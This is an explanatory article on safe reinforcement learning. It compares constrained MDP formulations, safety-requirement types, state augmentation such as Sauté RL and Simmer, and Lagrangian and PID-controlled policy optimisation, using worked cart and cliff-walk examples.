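# Safe reinforcement learning methods compared by training regime, human involvement and task structure

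## What are safe reinforcement learning methods, and how can they be sorted?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and observing what follows. Safe reinforcement learning also tries to limit the harm the program does. Mistakes made through trial and error matter little in a video game, but one excessive torque can ruin a robot's joint and one excessive dose can injure a patient. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) lists torque and dose limits among its examples of limits that must hold at every step.

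García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the field as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where it is important to perform reasonably or respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Safety during learning and safety during deployment are rather different problems, and much of the variety among methods comes from this difference.

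### Rewards, costs and limits

In reinforcement learning, the learner is called the agent, and everything it acts on is called the environment. At each time step, the agent observes a state, such as the position and speed of a warehouse cart, and picks an action, such as a steering angle. The environment then moves to a new state and gives a reward, a number that scores the step. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of rewards from a given moment on, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. A value function gives the expected return from a state, or from an action in a state, if the agent follows a given policy from there. A good estimate of this function lets the agent compare actions without carrying each one through to the end. This setup is a Markov decision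 process (MDP), which assumes that the current state contains everything about the past that is relevant to the future.

The simplest way to discourage harm is to subtract something from the reward, for instance 100 points whenever the cart hits a shelf. Someone then has to decide how many deliveries a collision is worth. Kushwaha and colleagues point out that such weighted sums need tuning and do not guarantee that the agent will respect any particular limit. The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps the two quantities apart. Beside the reward, the environment returns a cost at each step, a separate number that measures harm or risk, and the problem becomes:

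maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here J(π) is the expected return, J_c(π) is the expected total cost (discounted in the same way), and d is the cost limit. A problem may have several costs, each with its own limit.

Suppose the cart can take a fast aisle, which earns 10 and incurs a cost of 1, or a slow aisle, which earns 4 and incurs no cost, and the limit on average cost is 0.5. A policy that always takes the same aisle must take the slow one, and earns 4. A policy that tosses a coin earns 7 on average and meets the limit exactly. No fixed penalty reliably produces the coin toss. The fast aisle is better if the penalty is below 6 points per unit of cost, the slow aisle is better if it is above 6, and the two are equally good at exactly 6. Kushwaha and colleagues summarise the general result, which goes back to Eitan Altman's 1999 book on CMDPs. In a finite problem whose limits can be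 met, some optimal policy depends only on the current state, but it may have to choose between actions at random.

The requirement is mild because d limits only the average. In the same example, the cart reaches twice the limit on half its trips, and the policy still counts as safe. Designers can impose stricter requirements, such as no violation at any step, but a limit on the expected total is the standard form.

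A small CMDP with known transition probabilities can be solved without learning. Let x(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. The expected return is the sum of x(s, a)·r(s, a) over all states and actions, and the expected cost is the sum of x(s, a)·c(s, a). Both are linear in x, so a linear program can find the x that gives the highest return while staying within the cost limit and agreeing with the transition probabilities. Reinforcement learning is used when those probabilities are unknown or there are too many states to list. The agent must then estimate both sums from experience, and it may cause harm while gathering that experience.

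### Safety during training and safety afterwards

An agent can crash thousands of times during training and still end up with a policy that meets every limit. According to Kushwaha and colleagues, most theoretical results cover only that final policy. Training-time safety, which means keeping the intermediate policies within the limits too, is much harder and usually requires extra assumptions, such as a safe starting policy or well-behaved dynamics. Liu, Halev and Liu (2021) write in *Policy Learning with Constraints in Model-free Reinforcement Learning* that an agent with no model of its environment and no prior knowledge will inevitably violate its constraints, because it can find out what is harmful only by trying it.

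How much this matters depends on where the training happens. A crash in a simulator wastes some computing time. García and Fernández give the example of the helicopter task in a 2009 reinforcement learning competition. The winning entry seeded a population of neural networks with copies of error-free teacher policies, which sped up learning and, indirectly, reduced crashes. The competition scored performance after the learning phase and gave no separate credit for crashing less during it, but García and Fernández note that crashing less could be the more interesting property for a robot that learns on real hardware.

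### Whose experience the agent learns from

An on-policy method learns only from data gathered by the current policy or one very close to it. An off-policy method can also learn from data gathered by other policies, typically earlier versions of the same agent, while it continues to interact with the environment. It stores past transitions in a replay buffer and draws training examples from it. An offline method learns from a fixed dataset without interacting with the environment. García and Fernández describe deriving a policy from a teacher's demonstrations in this way as "off-line and, hence, safe". That inference holds for training, but after deployment the policy may still reach states that the demonstrations never covered.

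The cliff walk, the standard teaching example, can make on-policy methods look careful and off-policy methods look reckless. The section *Q-learning* of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* uses it to compare Sarsa (on-policy) with Q-learning (off-policy). The agent has to cross a grid from a start square to a goal square, and a cliff runs along the bottom edge between them. Every ordinary move earns −1. A step into the cliff earns −100 and sends the agent back to the start.

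Both algorithms keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), one for each action in each state, and both explore in the same way. Nine times in ten the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, and one time in ten it picks an action at random. After each move, the algorithm shifts its estimate for the action just taken some way towards a target:

- Sarsa: R + γ Q(S′, A′)
- Q-learning: R + γ max Q(S′, a), with the maximum over all actions a

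R is the reward just received, and S′ is the new state. In Sarsa's target, A′ is the action the agent takes next, even if it is chosen at random. Q-learning's target uses the action that currently looks best in S′, even if the agent doesn't take it.

Q-learning learned the values of the shortest path, along the edge, and the agent kept falling off because of its random moves. Sarsa learned a longer path through the upper part of the grid and collected more reward per episode during training. Sarsa's estimates include the effect of random moves, while Q-learning's leave them out from the next step on. With four possible moves, a random one points down a quarter of the time, so each step along the edge has a 2.5% chance of a fall, an expected loss of about 2.5 points before counting the walk back. Staying one row further up adds only two moves to the whole trip, a loss of 2 points.

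The edge path is best for an agent that has stopped exploring. Exploratory moves are the only source of randomness in this grid, so without them the agent reaches the goal by the shortest route and never falls. Sarsa's detour is better if the agent keeps making random moves. If the experimenter gradually reduces the share of random moves, both algorithms converge to the edge path, and their targets become identical when that share reaches zero.

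Q-learning led to more falls because it estimated the value of one way of behaving while the agent behaved in another. Off-policy learning is not unsafe in itself, since an off-policy method could just as well estimate the value of a policy that slips. Neither Q-learning nor Sarsa is a safe method in the CMDP sense, because neither has a cost limit. Sarsa stays away from the edge because of the size of the penalty for falling and the rate of exploration in this task, and with a milder penalty it would walk closer.

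### The algorithms that safe methods extend

Few current safe reinforcement learning methods are tabular. Most extend one of a handful of algorithms that use neural networks, and they keep that algorithm's data regime.

Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) is on-policy. It collects a batch of new experience and improves the policy while limiting how far action probabilities can move from their old values. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is also on-policy and is designed to limit these changes with less computation. It clips its objective so that large changes in the probabilities don't increase it further.

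The deep Q-network (DQN) is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. It learns from a replay buffer, which makes it off-policy. It suits problems with few discrete actions, because it has to compare the value estimates for all of them. Twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3) is also off-policy, but handles continuous actions such as motor torques. One network outputs a single action for each state, and two others, called critics, estimate that action's value. Training uses the lower estimate to reduce overestimation. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is also off-policy and is used mostly for continuous actions. It adds a bonus for randomness to the reward, so that the policy keeps trying alternatives.

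The safe versions usually keep the original algorithm's name or build on its method. Liu and colleagues describe constrained policy optimisation (CPO) as an extension of TRPO, and interior-point policy optimisation (IPO) as building on PPO. Kushwaha and colleagues mention constrained variants of TD3. They also list OmniSafe, a software library with versions of PPO, TRPO and SAC that use a Lagrange multiplier, which is an adjustable weight on cost.

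On-policy and off-policy methods have different drawbacks for safety. An on-policy method discards its data after each round of updates, so it needs more interaction to keep learning, which in a physical system means more exposure to accidents. An off-policy method reuses earlier data and can learn more from each accident, but its cost estimate then depends partly on what earlier policies did. Those policies may have behaved quite differently from the one whose cost the limit is supposed to bound.

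### The main families

Constrained on-policy methods gather fresh data and adjust each policy update, or the weight on cost, to bring the expected total cost under a limit. Constrained off-policy methods aim to meet the same limit using a cost critic, an estimate of future cost trained on replayed data. Offline methods learn from a fixed dataset. Model-based methods learn or use a model of the environment, so the agent can make some of its mistakes in the model instead of the real environment.

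The remaining families add a check on individual actions or bring people into training. A safety critic estimates the probability of future failure, and the agent uses it to reject risky actions or hand control to a separate recovery policy. A shield uses a model or a formal specification to block, replace or correct actions. In human intervention, a person watches the agent train and blocks or overrides its actions. Human feedback methods train a reward or cost signal on people's labels or comparisons of behaviour.

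Papers differ in how they use the terms "shield" and "safety filter". *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) uses "shield" only for components that engineers derive from a simplified, finite version of the problem, and "safety filter" for components that work directly on the original, often continuous states. These filters can operate both during training and after it. Kushwaha and colleagues put shields and filters in a single entry. This broad sense is more practical for comparing families of methods, since both kinds of component act between the agent's choice of an action and its execution.

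### Earlier classifications

García and Fernández sort methods into two groups. The first group changes the objective by considering the worst case, weighing return against risk, adding constraints, or using measures from finance. The second keeps the objective but changes exploration, using either outside knowledge (initial examples, demonstrations, or a teacher's advice) or a measure of risk.

An example from Matthias Heger, reproduced in the survey, shows how changing the objective can change which policy is preferred. One policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and a worst-case return of 44 + 2γ. The other has a return of 310 + 2γ on both measures. Someone who judges by the worst case would choose the second policy, giving up one point on average to avoid a very bad outcome. This criterion can be too cautious, though. The survey cites a 2003 test by Chris Gaskett in which a worst-case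 version of Q-learning was extremely pessimistic in a cliff world with random transitions.

This classification covers human involvement in detail. It separates agents that ask for help from teachers who step in unasked, and the teacher can be a simple controller with no special expertise. The survey acknowledges that the branches overlap, because a new objective also changes how the agent explores. None of the branches depends on whether the method is on-policy or off-policy, or on which base algorithm it extends. The survey appeared two years before CPO and lists constraints as one of four kinds of altered objective, whereas Kushwaha and colleagues now call the CMDP the prevalent formalism.

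Liu and colleagues sort methods by whether their constraints are cumulative, which bound a total or an average, or instantaneous, which apply at every step. This shows which safety requirement a method can meet, but little about how it learns. For example, Lagrangian relaxation appears under both types, and under the cumulative type it includes policy-gradient methods, a Q-learning method and an algorithm that learns from a fixed batch of data. They give human blocking a single row in their comparison, rating it good for performance and bad for scalability. The survey does not cover model-based methods.

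Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, organise their material around five questions: how to find a safe policy, how much training data that takes, and what applications, benchmarks and open challenges exist. They sort methods by whether they are model-based or model-free, and by the number of agents. The first distinction is hard to apply. Gu and colleagues class reward constrained policy optimisation, an algorithm by Chen Tessler and colleagues, as model-based, while Liu and colleagues discuss it in a survey restricted to model-free methods. Another algorithm appears in both the model-based and the model-free table of Gu and colleagues' review. The review's headings do not separate methods by whether they use replayed or fresh data, or by what people have to do.

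The most recent of the four, by Kushwaha and colleagues, has groups for constrained optimisation, shields, risk-sensitive methods and multi-agent methods. The first three groups are based on mechanism and the last on task, so a multi-agent shield belongs in two groups, and the summary table does list one twice. Off-policy learning is covered briefly under constrained optimisation, and human intervention under shields, but there is no group for offline learning or human feedback. The table can also obscure which base algorithm a method uses. It cites the same paper by Tessler and colleagues once for an actor-critic method and once for a constrained DQN, although Gu and colleagues describe it only as an actor-critic.

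### Four features for sorting

Each of these schemes serves its own purpose, and a survey of theory has little need to record human involvement. Someone choosing a method needs to know who must be involved, where the data will come from, what software the method builds on and whether it fits the task. Four features cover these questions.

Safe reinforcement learning methods can be sorted by whether they learn from the current policy's experience, a replay buffer or a fixed dataset. The data source largely determines how much new interaction, and so how much new risk, the training involves.

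Safe reinforcement learning methods can also be sorted by what people do. In those with the least human involvement, people only set up the task, as when a simulator registers crashes automatically. More often, someone specifies the constraint by writing down either a cost and a limit or a formal rule. People may also label data or intervene live. A method can combine these roles. In the intervention scheme that Liu and colleagues describe, a person blocks unsafe actions, and a program then learns to imitate the person from the record of those decisions.

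Safe methods can be sorted by base algorithm, because they inherit its requirements regardless of the safety mechanism added. A method that extends PPO needs fresh batches of data, and one that extends DQN needs discrete actions.

*Task structure* covers the type of actions, whether the task is divided into episodes with resets, the number of tasks and agents, and how much of the state the agent can observe. A cart that sees only part of the warehouse may not be able to tell whether an action is safe, even with a perfect rule for judging safety.

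The features constrain one another. A team with only a fixed dataset cannot use live intervention during training, because the agent takes no actions for anyone to block. A team that wants a person to approve each action needs a task slow enough for the person to keep up, and a method that learns in few enough steps for the person to review them all. Liu and colleagues regard human oversight as the only current way for a model-free agent to avoid every infeasible action, but they say it takes a prohibitive amount of human time in complex environments.

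## What forms can a safety requirement take?

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways to write a safety requirement, including a limit on expected total cost. In all seven, the agent maximises its expected return over an episode with steps t = 0 to H, and only the constraint differs. The cost at step t is cₜ, which is never negative, and uₜ is 1 if the state at step t is in a given set of unsafe states and 0 otherwise.

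| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d |
| Expected visits to unsafe states | E[Σ γᵗuₜ] ≤ d |
| Probability of ever failing | Pr(uₜ = 1 for some t) ≤ d |
| Expected cost at each step | E[cₜ] ≤ dₜ for every t |
| Total cost, almost surely | Pr(Σ γᵗcₜ ≤ d) = 1 |
| Cost at each step, almost surely, fixed threshold | Pr(cₜ ≤ d) = 1 for every t |
| Cost at each step, almost surely, changing threshold | Pr(cₜ ≤ dₜ) = 1 for every t |

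"Almost surely" means with probability 1. A changing threshold suits cases such as a speed limit that varies along a road.

Suppose a cart can take either of two routes. The short route earns 10 on average and fails with probability 0.2, while the long route earns 6 and never fails. If the limit on expected failures per trip is 0.05, the cart may take the short route a quarter of the time, because 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. It then earns 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7 on average. If failure must never occur, only the long route is left, and the cart earns 6. Wachi and colleagues expect that almost-sure requirements like this one usually bring more safety and less reward.

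A limit on expected cost at each step still limits an average. It controls when the risk may arise, but a cart that takes the short route a quarter of the time can meet the limit and still fail on some trips.

### Tail risk and rules about sequences

To limit the tail of the cost distribution, meaning the rare, very costly episodes, *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (2025) uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst fraction ε of episodes. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) defines it as

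CVaR = (1/ε) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − ε to 1,

where F⁻¹(u) is the cost that a share u of episodes does not exceed. The requirement is then CVaR ≤ d. With ε = 1, this is the ordinary limit on the average. As ε shrinks towards zero, it approaches a limit on the highest possible cost.

In the two-route example, suppose a failure has a cost of 1 and ε is 0.1. If the cart takes the short route on a share p of trips, it fails on 0.2p of all trips. If that is less than a tenth, the worst tenth of trips includes every failure, and its average cost is 0.2p/0.1 = 2p. A limit of 0.05 allows p to be at most 0.025, where the cart earns 6.1. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic as a method that trains against such a CVaR limit.

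Other requirements concern the order of events, for example "never enter the loading bay until the gate has closed". Linear temporal logic is a formal language for such rules, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A cost on the current state and action cannot express the loading-bay rule unless the state records whether the gate has closed. Wachi and colleagues do not include temporal logic among their seven formulations, but they note its use in shields.

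### Counting failures and counting unsafe steps

The probability of ever failing is hard to limit directly, because it depends on the whole episode. Wachi and colleagues describe a substitute from a 2015 paper by Masahiro Ono and colleagues, which is to limit the expected number of unsafe steps instead. This works because

Pr(u₀ = 1 or … or u_H = 1) ≤ Pr(u₀ = 1) + … + Pr(u_H = 1) = E[u₀] + … + E[u_H] = E[u₀ + … + u_H].

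The first step follows from Boole's inequality, by which the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The second holds because the expectation of a variable that is either 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1, and the last because expectations add. So if the expected number of unsafe steps is at most d, the probability of failure is also at most d. The sum has to be undiscounted, since discounting would count late failures at less than their full probability.

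The substitute is conservative because it can count one bad episode several times. Suppose a failed trip leaves the cart in an unsafe state for five steps. The short route then has 0.2 × 5 = 1 expected unsafe step, so a limit of 0.05 allows it on only 5% of trips. The cart fails on 1% of trips, although 5% is permitted, and earns 6.2 instead of 7. *Model-Based Actor-Critic with Chance Constraint for Stochastic System* (2020) reports the same effect in experiments, where policies were significantly safer than required. The substitute is exact if an episode can contain at most one unsafe step, for instance because the simulator stops at the first failure.

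Even an exact limit on the probability of failure can lead an agent to fail on purpose. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the agent minimises an expense such as energy. Doing nothing uses no energy and always fails, while trying uses 1 unit and succeeds half the time. If the required probability of success is 0.25, the lowest-expense policy tries only half the time and otherwise does nothing. This may be acceptable when violations are reversible, as when a building gets a little too warm, but saving fuel is no benefit if the aircraft crashes. The paper therefore counts only the expense of safe episodes. In a simulated delivery task with a required success probability of 0.6, this reduced the average expense of successful deliveries from 21.8 to 19.7.

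### The remaining budget

A limit on total cost does not directly tell an agent whether its next action is acceptable, because that depends on how much cost the episode has already incurred. A variable zₜ can keep track of what is left:

z₀ = d, and zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ)/γ.

Without discounting (γ = 1), if the cost limit is 1 and the first two actions cost 0.3 and 0.5, the third can cost at most 0.2. With γ below 1, dividing the remaining budget by γ at each step increases it, because later costs count for less in the total.

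Applying the update repeatedly gives

zₜ₊₁ = (d − (c₀ + γc₁ + … + γᵗcₜ)) / γᵗ⁺¹.

The action at step t satisfies cₜ ≤ zₜ exactly when zₜ₊₁ ≥ 0, meaning that the total cost up to and including step t is at most d. Costs are never negative, so if the total is within the limit after the last step, it was within the limit after every earlier step. The total-cost constraint therefore holds exactly when cₜ ≤ zₜ at every step from 0 to H.

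The lemma as printed in the survey by Wachi and colleagues stops the sum at step t − 1, which breaks the equivalence. For example, if the limit d is 1 and two actions have costs of 0.6 and 0.7, without discounting, the sum before the second action is 0.6. That is within the limit, but the second action's cost exceeds the remaining 0.4. This looks like a misprint, since the survey's proof uses the full sum.

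### Sauté RL and Simmer

An agent often cannot tell from the current state how much of the budget is left. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two paths that cross inside a hazardous area. Either path alone stays within the budget, but a robot that switches paths at the crossing exceeds it. To choose correctly there, the robot must know which way it came or how much of the budget it has used.

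Sauté RL, which Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Sauté RL*, adds zₜ to the state and changes the reward:

- if zₜ ≥ 0, the agent receives the usual reward
- if zₜ < 0, it receives a penalty of −n instead

With an infinite penalty, a policy can have a finite expected return only if it stays within the budget with probability 1. If some policy can meet the limit, an optimal policy for the new problem therefore also solves the problem with an almost-sure limit on total cost. In practice the penalty n is finite, so the two problems are only approximately equivalent.

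The method wraps the environment. After each action, the wrapper reads the cost, updates z, adds z to the agent's observation and adjusts the reward. The base algorithm, whether on-policy or off-policy, can then treat the problem as an ordinary MDP without a constraint. Old transitions in a replay buffer remain valid because the new z and the penalty can be computed from the recorded z and cost, whichever policy chose the action.

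In the 2022 experiments, Sauté versions of PPO, TRPO and SAC kept every test trajectory within the budget on a pendulum swing-up task, while CPO and versions that use a Lagrange multiplier exceeded it on some trajectories. Each test used 100 trajectories per policy, too few to distinguish a failure probability of zero from one of a few in a thousand. On Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, a few Sauté trajectories exceeded the budget. A CVaR limit meant to approximate the almost-sure one still left a significant number of violations. Raising the penalty n from 0 to 100 reduced violations on a double pendulum, but values of 10,000 and above brought some back, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems.

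Because the budget d is the starting value of z, one policy can work for several budgets. Policies trained on budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100 stayed within budgets of 40 and 80 more reliably than policies trained only on a budget of 60.

Sauté RL does not prevent violations during training, because the agent still has to exceed its safety budget to discover the penalty. Simmer, the method in the other 2022 paper by Sootla and colleagues, reduces these violations by starting with a small budget and gradually raising it to the real one. A controller raises the budget faster when costs are well below it and lowers it when they are well above it. On the pendulum, fewer training trajectories broke the limit with Simmer than with Sauté PPO, although an initial burst of violations remained. Simmer needs more interaction with the environment, since the agent in effect learns a series of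 policies.

Sootla and colleagues also recommend the extra variable, z, for limits on average cost. On the pendulum, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier had trouble converging without z, but with z it almost never violated the average limit. A standard finite CMDP has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, so they go too far for average limits when they argue that the optimal policy must depend on z. A more likely reason for the improvement, which they also give, is that the agent gets information about its costs from z throughout the episode.

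*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) adapts the idea to offline learning by adding the remaining budget to the state. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) adapts it to tasks that never end and have a limit on long-run average cost. The added variable tracks accumulated violation, which later restraint can reduce, and the penalty for each further violation is bounded. For problems with finitely many states, Yu, Bae and Lee prove that with high probability lost reward and total violation both grow roughly in proportion to √T over T steps. The average violation per step therefore shrinks towards zero, but individual steps can still be unsafe.

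### Can an average limit become a per-step limit?

Wachi and colleagues claim that a limit on expected total cost converts to limits on expected cost at each step, E[cₜ] ≤ E[zₜ] for every t. This is correct for any single policy, by the same argument as before but with averages in place of individual costs. But E[zₜ] depends on how much the policy spends before step t, so each policy has its own thresholds. The survey's definition of a conversion is stricter, because it requires the new constraint to allow exactly the same policies as the old one and the thresholds to be given as part of the problem.

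The two-route example shows that this is impossible in general. Suppose the cart makes two trips, with a limit of 0.2 on total expected failures, and someone repairs it after any failure so that the second trip always starts the same way. "Short, then long" meets the limit, and so does "long, then short". Per-step thresholds that allow both plans must allow the short route on each trip, so they also allow "short, then short", which gives 0.4 expected failures. Redefining the cost doesn't help, because the expected cost of each trip depends only on the route taken on that trip. The claim holds only if the thresholds may change with the policy, but then the learner has to re-estimate them after every update, which is no easier than checking the total.

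The almost-sure version works better in practice. Its threshold zₜ also depends on the past, but the agent can calculate it from costs it has already incurred. In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) assume that the agent learns each threshold only when it reaches that step. They say their almost-sure per-step problem does not cover limits on expected total cost. However, they convert a special case, limits on expected visits to unsafe states, and the resulting thresholds again depend on the policy.

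If the discounted per-step thresholds add up to at most d, any policy that meets them also meets the limit on the total. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) sets each threshold by dividing the remaining budget by the number of steps left. With a budget of 1 and ten steps, the first action may have a cost of up to 0.1. If its cost is zero, the second may have a cost of up to 1/9. The total cannot exceed the budget as long as the cost estimates are accurate and an acceptable fallback action always exists. However, the agent cannot take a first action with a cost of 0.5, even if the other nine would have no cost.

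In four simulated driving tasks, a shield using this budget rule reduced a DQN agent's average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. It is unclear how much of that reduction came from the rule, because the shield also tightened its thresholds in dense traffic and Tomashevskiy compared it only with an agent that had no shield.

### When the guarantees apply

The form of a safety requirement tends to correlate with when a method can guarantee it. Wachi and colleagues list 18 algorithms that learn by interaction under a limit on expected total cost. Twelve have no theoretical safety guarantee, five have one that applies after convergence, and one has a guarantee that also covers training. Sauté RL and Simmer, which limit total cost almost surely, have guarantees only after convergence. Of the ten algorithms that limit cost at each step almost surely, nine have guarantees that also cover training.

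An agent can compare an action's cost with a per-step threshold before acting, whereas the expected total cost depends on everything a new policy will go on to do. The agent still needs to know the action's cost, which MASE (Wachi et al., 2023) estimates with a margin of error. The algorithm allows only actions whose upper estimate is below the threshold. If no action qualifies in the current state, the agent makes an emergency stop and starts a new episode, and the algorithm penalises the action that led to that state. The safety guarantee holds only if the margin of error is valid and the agent can always make an emergency stop, which may mean calling a person.

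The survey's four algorithms that constrain the probability of ever failing do not fit the pattern, because all four have guarantees during training even though the requirement covers a whole episode. Wachi and colleagues note that most work on this requirement relies on approximations or extra assumptions, and one of the four assumes known linear dynamics. Safety during training seems to depend at least as much on what the designer knows in advance as on how the constraint is written.

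## How do on-policy methods keep to a cost limit?

On-policy methods search for the policy that a linear program would give if the problem were small enough and well enough understood to solve that way.

### The exact solution

The unknowns in the linear program are the discounted visit counts x(s, a) described earlier, also called visit frequencies. The full program is:

maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)

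subject to Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ d, with every x(s, a) ≥ 0,

and, for every state s, Σₐ x(s, a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′).

Here ρ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P gives the transition probabilities. The last condition requires visits to a state to equal the starts there plus the discounted transitions into it, which rules out frequencies that no policy could produce. In the resulting policy, the probability of action a in state s is x(s, a) divided by the sum of x over all actions in s.

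Kushwaha and colleagues multiply x by 1 − γ so the frequencies add up to 1. The cost limit must then be (1 − γ)d, but they leave it at d. With γ = 0.99, the program as printed would allow a hundred times the intended cost.

In the two-route example, with x and y as the shares of short and long trips, the program maximises 10x + 6y subject to x + y = 1 and 0.2x ≤ 0.05. The solution is the same one-quarter mixture as before, which earns 7.

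The linear program also limits how much randomness an optimal policy needs. It has an optimal solution at a corner of the feasible region, where the number of positive frequencies is at most the number of visited states plus the number of cost limits. Every visited state needs at least one positive frequency, so with a single cost limit there can be only one extra. Some optimal policy therefore randomises in at most one state, and only between two actions. The two-route example needs a randomised policy with just one constraint, although Kushwaha and colleagues associate such policies with multiple constraints.

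### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method replaces the limit with an adjustable price on cost. For a multiplier λ ≥ 0, define

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d).

With λ fixed, λd is constant, so maximising L over policies is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r − λc. The maximum, g(λ), is at least as high as the best return within the limit, because L(π, λ) ≥ J(π) for any policy that meets the limit. The lowest value of g is therefore the tightest of these upper bounds, and in a finite CMDP whose limit some policy can meet, it equals the best return within the limit.

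The slope of g at λ is d − J_c(π), where π is the best policy for that λ. Moving λ against the slope gives the multiplier update:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_c(π) − d)),

where α is a learning rate. The price rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while there is slack.

In the two-route example, g(λ) = max(10 − 0.2λ, 6) + 0.05λ. This function falls from 10 at λ = 0 to its minimum of 7 at λ = 20, then rises. The multiplier at the minimum is the rate at which the reward increases as the cost limit rises. Raising the limit from 0.05 to 0.06 lets the cart take the short route on 30% of trips, which increases its average reward by 20 × 0.01, from 7 to 7.2.

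The method finds the right λ here but not the right policy. At λ = 20, the short route has a penalised reward of 10 − 20 × 0.2 = 6, the same as the long route. Every mixture of the two therefore has the same penalised reward, so maximising it does not single out the one-quarter mixture.

A learner that always picks the better route will swing between them. Suppose α = 20 and λ starts at 19.5. The short route looks better, but its failure rate exceeds the limit by 0.15, so λ rises by 3 to 22.5. The long route now looks better, and its failure rate is 0.05 below the limit, so λ falls by 1 per round until it returns to 19.5 and the cycle starts again. Over the four rounds, the cart fails on 5% of trips and earns 7 on average, exactly as the linear program prescribes. No single policy in the cycle achieves this, because one fails four times as often as the limit allows and the other three earn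 only 6. A designer could get the optimal policy by storing all four and drawing one at random before each trip, but not by deploying only the last one. A smaller α keeps λ closer to 20, but the policy still switches between routes.

The multiplier can behave the same way. For a fixed policy, the λ between 0 and some maximum that minimises L is the maximum when cost is above the limit and zero when cost is below it. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this response "bang-bang" and note that rewarding the policy for randomness does not remove it. Their method avoids it by running a short numerical search for each new multiplier, and it kept mean cost within the limit in all six test settings.

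### PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and RCPO

In practice, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian adjust the policy and the multiplier λ gradually. They gather a batch of experience, update λ from the batch's average cost, and take a limited policy step with PPO or TRPO. The policy step uses the advantage A of an action, which is how much more total reward the action brings than the policy's average behaviour in that state. The cost advantage A_c is the same comparison for cost. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the change to the base algorithm as replacing the reward advantage A with A − λA_c.

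Chen Tessler and colleagues introduced reward constrained policy optimisation (RCPO) in 2018. It extends an actor-critic algorithm, which trains a policy together with a value estimate. RCPO includes the penalty in the reward and trains a single critic on the result, so the critic goes out of date whenever the penalty weight λ changes. To avoid this, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel train separate critics for reward and cost in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020).

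Tessler and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, their method converges to a policy within the limit. One assumption is that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues point out that, because of this slow change, many policies may break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

### Why costs oscillate, and how PID control damps them

Gradual updates do not remove the swings. Let p be the share of trips on the short route, and suppose the learner changes p in proportion to the gain from doing so. Then

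dp/dt = 4 − 0.2λ and dλ/dt = α(0.2p − 0.05).

Suppose p starts above a quarter. The multiplier rises until p has fallen to a quarter, but at that moment λ is at its peak, so p keeps falling. By the time λ is back at 20, p is well below a quarter and λ is still dropping. Combining the two equations gives

d²p/dt² = −0.04α(p − 0.25),

which also describes a weight on a frictionless spring. The policy passes through the right mixture again and again without stopping there.

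Stooke and colleagues analyse the general case, building on 1988 work by John Platt and Alan Barr. The curvature of the reward and cost, as functions of the policy's parameters, normally damps the oscillations. In the two-route example both functions are straight lines, so the oscillations are not damped.

Stooke and colleagues observe that the standard multiplier is a running sum of past violations, which engineers call integral control. They add the two other parts of a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, the standard controller in industry:

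λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D).

Δ is the current excess, J_c − d. I is the running sum of Δ, which the algorithm keeps at or above zero. D is the increase in cost since the previous iteration, or zero if the cost fell. The three K values are settings the designer chooses.

The proportional term adds −0.04K_P dp/dt to the spring equation. This acts as friction, so p settles at a quarter. The derivative term raises λ while the cost is still approaching the limit. The integral term is still needed because λ has to stay at 20 at the solution, where the excess and its growth are both zero and the other two terms therefore contribute nothing.

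Stooke and colleagues built this controller into PPO and tested it on Safety Gym. With integral control alone, costs oscillated or overshot the limit in most environments. Raising the integral gain K_I removed the oscillations but made the penalty jump between extremes and lowered the final return. Adding the proportional term kept violations low and returns high over a wide range of K_I, and the derivative term removed an initial overshoot on a task where a four-legged robot presses buttons.

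Multiplying all rewards by 10 makes the correct λ ten times larger, so the old controller settings no longer suit the task. To correct for this, Stooke and colleagues scaled the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient. In one navigation task, learning then looked almost the same whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

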